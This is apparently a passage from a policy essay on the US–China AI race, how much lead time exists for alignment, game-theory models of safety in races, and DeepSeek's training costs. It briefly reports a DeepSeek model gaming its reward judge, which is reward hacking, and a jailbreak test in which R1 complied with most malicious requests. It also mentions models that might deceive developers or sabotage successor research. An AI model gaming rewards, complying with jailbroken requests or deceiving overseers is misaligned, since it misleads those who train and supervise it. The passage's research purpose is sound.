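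The US could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the American lead, Alexander's figures imply that the lead would shrink by three to six days.

Alexander considered the objection that a rule might really add 10% to the cost of training, and that there might be ten such rules. Together they would double the cost and cut the American advantage to five to one. On the same conversion, that is a loss of roughly four to seven months, which could be the whole measured lead. He replied that anyone worried about losses of this size should worry more about selling chips to China, which could reduce the advantage to about two to one. This is a fair criticism of politicians who oppose safety rules but support chip sales, though the ten rules could still use up the lead.

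Alexander's estimate also covers a different kind of rule from those Amodei later proposed. The 2025 bills mainly required companies to test their models and publish their safety policies. By contrast, a 90-day wait can delay progress by up to three months even if it adds almost nothing to the cost of training. Alexander accepted that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that competition with China would then be a relevant objection. He also thought some safety rules could help the US stay ahead, since protecting a data centre against a rogue AI also protects it against Chinese spies.

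### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian doubted that the US would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. People in Washington told Qian that tighter restrictions on China would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none of them could say how large a lead they needed. American policy seemed to be based on the assumption that a larger lead was always better. Qian feared that "get ahead first" would become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

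Qian described how people who see that Chinese models are behind find other reasons to worry, such as China's electricity supply and Chinese researchers going home. Qian concluded that neither would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but Qian argued that this cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

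David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China", as 80,000 Hours reported, and concluded that every month counts. His estimate agrees with most of the measurements, but his conclusion is the opposite of Amodei's.

Sacks has a point about uncertainty, but it is a reason to keep some of the lead in reserve. Epoch's gap has been as short as four months, so a government that plans around the average could have less time than it expects. With a six-month lead and a two-month reserve, the US could still stop for about 4.4 months at v = 0.9. To answer Qian, it could announce in advance how large the reserve is and who will measure the lead, so that nobody can quietly raise the target later. Anthropic's 14-day wait also suggests that at least one company is willing to give up a little time now.

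How the US widens its lead also affects how much time there is for alignment. Slowing China down gains time before any given model arrives in either country. If the US speeds up its own research instead, dangerous models arrive sooner, and alignment researchers may end up with less time than before even though the lead has grown.

### What the leader does next

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the US would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would know that AGI was possible and have much better clues about how to build it. They would hurry to build their own and could borrow or steal from the American one. The US could try to sabotage their projects, seek a ban backed by air strikes, share its AGI with China, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern doubted that supporters of a race had chosen any of these,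 and did not count asking the AGI for a plan as an answer.

Supporters of the model-by-model plan partly answer this by proposing to spend the year aligning the next generation, but that makes only American models safer. When China's AGI arrives a year later, it may have had none of the same checks. Parrack answers that the US could use its larger supply of computing power to run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That might work against hacking if the defenders are aligned and defence is not much harder than attack. Amodei wanted to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, and a lead might help by giving the US something to offer in exchange for restraint.

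China might act before the offer was made. Bauschard cited a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A nine-month lead would give American developers more time for alignment than a six-month one, but it would also give China more reason to act before they had used that time.

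## What game theory and simulation games say about safety in a race

A country that pulls ahead in AI gains time for safety work but may frighten its rival into taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows both effects in a simple mathematical model. Later researchers have added trailing competitors who grow desperate, catastrophes worse than losing the race, and choices that each side can revise as it goes on.

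### Safety as lead divided by enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, there is a disaster.

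Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only with a safety level just below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

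- If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e).
- If it undercuts the leader, it expects at most s − D.

These are equal when s = D/e. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the follower would undercut it. With a lower level, the leader would still win but would run more risk without gaining anything. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or full safety if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, but they explain it in words and leave out the algebra. The model also has less safe equilibria, in which the follower threatens to take so few precautions that it would regret winning. D/e is the safest equilibrium and the only one that does not depend on such a threat.

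| | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a national push | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The push raises only the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The push raises the lead and enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

Race framing therefore makes the leader safer in this model only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. Here the lead grows by a third, so the benefit disappears once enmity also grows by a third, to about 0.67.

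Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the trailing team's. If the US is ahead, the relevant enmity is how much China fears an American victory. American politicians who promise dominance could raise that fear even if their own view of China stays the same.

The model measures D relative to the time that full safety precautions add, so a lead in months does not determine D on its own. If full precautions add 20 months, a six-month lead gives a D of 0.3. If alignment turns out to be harder and they add 40 months, the same lead gives a D of 0.15. With enmity at 0.5, this change lowers safety from 0.6 to 0.3.

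### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when teams know less about each other. The table uses their formulas to show the probability of disaster when teams' capabilities vary by as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
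|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because no team can discover that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Full information can be more or less dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability. If capabilities vary twice as much and enmity is 1, two teams run a 42% risk with full information and a 33% risk when each knows only its own capability.

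Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Because CAISI and Epoch AI publish measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models, the two countries are closer to the last column than to the first. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that more secrecy might help where enmity is high, but warned that it could make agreements harder to reach.

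### Followers who are close enough to gamble

In the 2013 model, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found that a larger lead can still make the race as a whole more dangerous. It models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without risk.

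In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a gap between leader and follower depends on how capable the follower is and on enmity, and raising enmity never reduced the risk. A follower that is very far behind gives up, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. One that has drawn level can be more careful, because it understands the technology well enough to get the same performance at less risk. The danger comes from a follower in between, which may gamble if it has a reasonable chance of winning with what it already has and strongly fears losing. The leader may then take more risk too, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

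*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among human players. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also reacted to their opponent's choice in the previous round.

China is probably the middle kind of follower. Its best models are several months behind, but one of them has already completed a simulated attack on a company's whole network. Export controls that lengthen the lead from six months to nine might therefore increase the danger, while much stricter controls might make China give up. But Stafford and colleagues warned against such general conclusions and thought reducing enmity might be better than adjusting the lead.

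They also found that partial progress on safety can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the follower catches up. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race, although further cuts would make it less likely again. The danger for model-by-model alignment is that a repair could persuade a government to hurry without making it safe to do so.

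### When states would pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence out of self-interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Several of its authors work at KU Leuven, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

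Each state either pauses, which carries no risk of losing control, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its choice depends on the size of the lead, how uncertain the outcome of the race is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The winner's advantage plays the same role as enmity in the 2013 model. The main change from that model is that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to the rival.

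Roussel and colleagues found four regimes:

- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- In Trust, each would pause if it expected the other to pause, and would otherwise race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The table shows how much harm a catastrophe must cause, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, before each state pauses. It uses the preprint's formulas for a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty. The clear leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy.

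| Choice | Even race | Race with a clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

If both states think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good, an even race is in the Trust regime, where they could pause together if each believed the other would. If one state is clearly ahead, the same beliefs put the race in the Subversion regime. A US lead makes it easier for the US to pause alone but harder to persuade China to join.

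A September 2026 opinion column in The New Indian Express called Amodei's first essay on pacing "a Subversion document" because the essay assumes that China will not stop and relies on export controls to keep it from overtaking. The columnist objected that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips does not make it more afraid. The columnist is right that export controls do not end Subversion, but a larger lead still makes the follower less likely to win by racing. In the example above, if the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower wins about 38% of the time and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7%. If the lead doubles, the follower wins about 8% of the time and the risk falls to 1.1%. If both race, the risk is 15%.

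A smaller advantage for the winner could also bring the follower into a pause. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a follower facing a clear leader will join a pause once a catastrophe is 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 3.6 times. Both states in the example would then stop. The columnist pointed out that American officials talk as if the advantage were at its maximum. He quoted Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

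Roussel and colleagues thought a joint pause was becoming more likely because people increasingly feared losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government action from 2023 to 2025. Trump's opposition in 2026 to slowing down suggests public concern does not always influence policymakers.

### Whether racing is in a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to assume and change them in three steps. The payoffs only rank outcomes by a state's preference and don't measure how much it prefers one to another.

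| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The bottom row is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does.

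Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that racing adds several dangers, including misaligned AI, misuse, and a preventive war by the side that expects to lose. Better alignment would not remove all of these, because addressing some of them requires laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate however capable AI becomes.

They also answered the argument that a faster race helps alignment research because that research needs more capable models. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to use each generation before the next replaces it, so they reach every level of capability having done less safety research. This reasoning applies directly to model-by-model alignment.

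For the second step, they argued that a winner might need a very large lead to dominate its rival, and that theft or sabotage could prevent such a lead.

The case depends heavily on the third step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that racing was no longer the dominant strategy after the second step. But a state that races at that stage never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. A state has a selfish reason to hold back only when mutual restraint becomes more valuable than racing alone. Someone who thinks China would cheat, or that nobody could detect cheating, can accept every warning about the dangers and still want to race.

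Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, and they thought such certainty unrealistic. They reasoned that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race, while its decision to race can provoke the other to do the same. In 2025 they also argued that no real race was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers, but Trump's remarks make that claim harder to defend in 2026.

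States may also race even when they know the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which states race even though they expect a net loss, because being first is still better than being second. A voluntary pause does not change those payoffs, so the paper recommends measures that do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in this position might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

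### What players did in simulation games

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, people play governments and technology companies, such as the US, China, Google and Baidu, that are trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

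In the simulation games, companies typically emphasised safety when they talked to governments but often gave it lower priority internally. Players usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying it.

Players could agree to slow down, but usually only after a government had stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or partnering with them. Even then, players struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most frequent events in the games. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

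As they ran more games, the facilitators became more worried about war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning", especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In the 2013 model's terms, such an agreement would lower enmity, because the loser would have less to fear.

The game is fairly weak evidence about what governments would do. The results come from the memories of facilitators who had helped create the game, collected by an independent interviewer in structured interviews. They designed it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules put players in race-like conditions, so it cannot show how likely a race is. It is better evidence of how people behave once they believe they are in a race, though the players did not have to live with the consequences.

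### When safety is a new decision for every model

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers choose a safety level once for the whole race. Roussel and colleagues list the same simplification as a limitation of their own model. Developers who align AI one model at a time choose again for each generation, which changes the problem in several ways.

First, a leader cannot use the same lead twice. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower is willing to go as low as 0.3. The difference equals the lead, so the leader finishes barely ahead. If another generation follows, the two sides start even, D is zero, and the formula gives a safety level of zero. A leader who expects several more generations has to take fewer precautions in this one or rebuild its lead between them.

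The follower may also keep building its AI after it loses the race. If it later finishes at a safety level of 0.3, and the two risks are independent, the chance that neither side causes a disaster is 18%. The leader might prevent this by helping the follower with safety or by stopping the follower's project.

Risk can also accumulate over the course of a race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams decide each round whether to take precautions. The probability of a disaster rises with the number of rounds in which the winner skipped them, so a team that is careful with its last model can still face a disaster because it skipped precautions on earlier ones.

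*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. There is no danger as long as the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time until safety research catches up, even if both companies have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

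If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. If the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at full speed whatever the other company does is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two companies that are level would each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing. But a company that is slightly ahead gets only 0.340 if it slows down briefly and its rival never does, so it prefers to race. Race framing could do harm in such cases by convincing each side that the other will never slow down, even when both would be better off if they did.

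In this model, the leader and follower reach joint pacing when the leader lets the follower catch up and both then advance no faster than safety research. Amodei, by contrast, wanted the US to slow down and stay ahead. The leader gives up its whole lead only if AI has not already gone too far beyond what safety research can handle. Otherwise, waiting for safety research to catch up would take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, which is another reason to automate that research if developers can trust the results.

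Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies that want to maximise profits, though they thought the results might also apply to the US and China. Profits may be a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed its survival was at stake.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Their conclusion about information differs from that of the 2013 model. If each side chooses its speed only once, it uses what it knows about its rival to decide how much safety to give up. If it can choose again, it can also check whether the rival is keeping to a slower pace, and speed up if it is not. American companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months, so Chinese officials would struggle to tell whether those companies had slowed down. Embedded evaluators could tell one American company what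 another was doing, but they would reassure China only if it could see their findings and believed them.

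## DeepSeek and the response to efficient Chinese models

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. DeepSeek had also reported spending less than $6 million to train the model R1 was built on. Technology shares plunged. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) described how the figure challenged assumptions about what frontier AI costs. If Chinese companies could follow so cheaply, the US lead might leave little time for alignment work.

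### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek first trained a general model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). V3 has 671 billion adjustable parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which saves a lot of computing. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. An early version, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate at this stage and earned rewards mainly for correct answers. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

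The table combines the costs in that paper with those in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for fine-tuning R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
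| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These figures cover only chip time. DeepSeek said the V3 total excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 total excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model. The $2 is an assumed rent, and DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out. According to unconfirmed reports, the company had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which would have cost around $1 billion. It trained V3 on 2,048 chips, or about 4% of that.

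DeepSeek's figures are plausible for what they cover. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general rules about model size and data to predict that training V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

V3's cost advantage over American models was less striking than the headlines suggested. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. A model half as capable, trained a year later, should therefore cost about an eighth as much, so V3 was on trend at best. He thought it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. It was new, however, for a Chinese company to be the first to show the expected saving.

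Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 because R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that he had passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind a well-known reasoning test considered more important than R1.

I think R1-Zero and R1 also matter for careful alignment because DeepSeek trained them so quickly. The two runs took about 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days. Designing the method took longer, but a developer that already has the method and a strong base model could add a major new ability in less time than Anthropic's 14-day wait. An audit of the base model would provide little information about the final model.

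DeepSeek also found that the method works best where a computer can check the answer. To train for helpfulness, it had to use another model as the judge. A model in training learned to exploit that judge, so its reward kept rising while its coding performance fell. DeepSeek therefore limited this kind of training to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Cheap reinforcement learning may thus speed up mathematics and coding more than it speeds up alignment, an imbalance that Chen, Wen and Kirchner later worried about.

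### What American companies and officials did

BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduced a post from 28 January in which Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reported that he added that OpenAI would mostly continue with its research roadmap. He named no model and gave no dates. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. OpenAI had said in December that it would release the smaller o3-mini around the end of January, and it did so on the 31st, as planned. The post shows that Altman wanted OpenAI to look quick to respond, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI moved any release forward and no evidence that it shortened a safety test.

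Trump called DeepSeek's release a wake-up call for American industry. In an interview with ChinaTalk after R1's release, Amodei recommended banning sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Trump's government restricted those sales in April 2025 but reversed its decision in July. By the spring of 2026, the White House science office had published a memo on copying models through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. These measures might lengthen the American lead, but none of them required American companies to use any of that lead for safety.

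### Whether efficiency weakens export controls

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls "even more existentially important". When training becomes cheaper, companies usually spend the same amount or more on a better model, so an efficient method gives the largest advantage to whoever has the most chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. He wrote that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion.

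In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that if export controls put the US two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its models safe. If China advanced at nine-tenths of the usual American pace, it would gain 5.4 months while the US paused for six, and the US would still be more than a year and a half ahead. Amodei called this a guess and said it might prove futile. He preferred slowing China's progress to speeding up American research.

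Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded instead that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to do more with less. Amodei replied in his essay that a shortage of chips was not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since the company probably had a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, gave a more mixed answer in his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He concluded that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but had also made China work harder on its own chips. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese firms supplied nearly 41% of it in 2025. Because that market is restricted, their share could still be a small number of chips. Anthropic's policy paper on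 AI leadership, *2028* (2026), cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

How much the controls help alignment therefore depends on when AGI arrives. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. On that schedule, the controls could protect a stop of several months, but not the AI Futures Project's proposed delay until 2040, because China might have its own chips by then. A delay that long would depend on China's agreement.

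### Distillation and safeguards

OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

The later accusations concern deliberate campaigns. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security told the Senate that Chinese companies were using distillation to compensate for their shortage of computing power (Chhabra, 2025). In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described Chinese companies opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. All three companies have a commercial interest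 in stopping cheap competitors, though that does not make the accusations false.

Chan took the campaigns seriously but thought they did not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to published innovations such as DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method that lets a model process long texts with less computation, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, has adopted. By the spring of 2026 DeepSeek had released V4, which CAISI placed about eight months behind the American frontier. Anthropic also cited reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on American chips that the US bans from sale to China. Engineering, distillation and smuggled chips may all have contributed to Chinese progress.

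Chinese models seem to lag American ones further in safeguards than in capabilities. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as much better when combined with a separate risk-control system. But anyone can download R1 and run it without that system, or train it further in ways that weaken its safeguards. Anthropic reported that when CAISI tested a later version of R1 with a common jailbreaking technique, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons much less often than American frontier models did. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations.

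These evaluations mostly test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. They don't show whether it would deceive its developers or sabotage research on its successor, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment. They still lend some support to Amodei's concern that Chinese developers who pulled ahead would have taken less care.

### What Anthropic wanted the lead for

Anthropic's paper contrasts two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US has closed the loopholes in its export controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, China is only a few months behind because of distillation, foreign data centres and looser controls.

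The paper warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. This supports a longer lead, and 12 months would be enough for four of the twelve-week steps imagined earlier. But in the favourable scenario, the US uses its lead to set international rules, strengthen its cyber defences and sell American AI abroad. Anthropic did not include a pause to check models among those uses, although Amodei had suggested one to ChinaTalk the year before. Qian's worry about "get ahead first" applies here, because a government could adopt every measure in the paper without developers slowing down.

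Anthropic said that a large lead would give the US its best chance of working with China on safety. It also objected to the word "race" because the term suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

### Whether the followers would slow down too

DeepSeek's efficiency supports two opposite conclusions about a pause. The more common one is that efficient followers shrink the lead and leave less time to check each model. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model after about 20 months. If the follower's computing power also triples every year, the wait falls to about 11 months. Chinese models have trailed the leading models by about seven months.

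But some of the reasons the Chinese lag is so short could disappear if American companies paused. This is the follower-dependence argument, which ChinaTalk's December article made in part. Chinese companies can also use American models as research assistants, and an American success can help them even when they cannot copy it directly. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply copy it. DeepSeek still knew that this kind of reinforcement learning could work, and it released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

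A simple model shows how much this could matter. The follower moves at speed *a* when it has nothing to copy, where 1 is the leader's usual speed. Copying adds to that speed in proportion to how far behind the follower is. I set this boost so that the follower stays seven months behind while the leader keeps its usual speed. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after 7 × ln(1/*a*)/(1 − *a*) months.

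| Follower's speed with nothing to copy | Time to catch up if the leader stops | Lead after 14 months if the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 7 months | None |
| Half the leader's | 9.7 months | 2.6 months |
| A quarter of the leader's | 12.9 months | 3.4 months |

In the bottom row, the US could stop completely for almost twice as long as in the top row before losing its lead. At half speed, it would never lose its lead, because the lag would settle at about 2.3 months. But all three rows start with the same steady seven-month gap, so we cannot tell from the gap so far which row is correct.

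We would also learn little from a short trial pause. The follower would still have seven months of American progress to copy at the start, so even a very dependent one would look fast. After three months it would be 4.4 months behind in the bottom row and 4 in the top row, a difference smaller than the disagreements among current estimates of the lead. After six months the gaps would be 2.6 and 1 months, which researchers might be able to tell apart, but the US would have lost most of its lead by then.

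Several cheaper kinds of evidence could help:

- *Abilities that American companies hold back.* In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. If Chinese companies depend on copying, they should improve more slowly at hacking than at tasks where the best American models are on sale. Kimi K3's weak results in hacking fit this, though a shortage of chips could also explain them.
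- *Lost access.* In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models, wherever they operate. If companies that had relied on Claude then fell behind other Chinese companies, that would support dependence. If they did not, the reason might be that fraudulent accounts had kept them supplied.
- *Chinese firsts.* If Chinese companies begin to reach important abilities before any American company, they probably need less help than the argument assumes.

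Even with better evidence, the argument would still have a limit. A pause stops the supply of new American models, but the old ones remain on sale, and Chinese researchers could keep using them to speed up their own work. If those models are already good enough to do much of AI research, Chinese researchers may not slow down much.

On the other hand, Chinese companies' dependence on American research could make their models safer. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's alignment methods. If American companies used a pause in capabilities development to work on alignment and published what they learned, Chinese companies would have more safety research and fewer new capabilities to copy.

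### Whether China is racing to AGI

It also matters whether China would try to overtake an American leader that had stopped. Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He cited the 2017 national AI plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research and government services. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, attributes the focus on other kinds of progress partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on industry. Planned spending is consistent with this account. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

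But if Chinese companies emphasise efficiency partly because they lack chips and money, their behaviour does not show what they would do with more of both. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about trying to achieve AGI. Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, argued that the Chinese party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary, and wants to combine it with wide adoption. Its analysis drew on policy documents and on the behaviour of companies, which is weaker evidence of what the party wants.

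Chhabra quoted Xi Jinping as telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra seems right to read this as a commitment to AI leadership, but a country can want to lead in AI without expecting AGI soon or organising its effort around it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* likewise found a real difference in direction between the two countries, but argued that it obscured more fundamental questions, such as how well each can finance and use AI.

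If Chan is right, an American pause is less risky than the race framing suggests. Chinese companies would probably keep improving their models until they caught up, because better models attract customers. To go further, they would have to run the expensive experiments that American companies now pay for, and a government that mainly wants useful AI has less reason to fund them. The Chinese government might change its mind if it came to see AI as a winner-take-all race.

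Official plans are a poor guide to how Beijing responds when Americans call for pacing. Amodei said in early 2025 that, as he understood it, China had shown little interest when the US sent a delegation to discuss AI safety. A government that does not expect AGI soon might accept a limit well above its own best models, since the limit would barely constrain it. It might also suspect that the limit is meant to keep China in second place, especially when the proposal comes from people who want tighter export controls. We would learn more from Beijing's response to a specific offer, with limits that bind both sides and a way to check them, than from its general statements.

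Chan described how American restrictions under Trump and Biden led Chinese policymakers to prioritise self-sufficiency in chips, and he compared the resulting programme to the Manhattan Project. He saw no such programme for AGI, but an American one might likewise give China a reason to start its own.

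## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI

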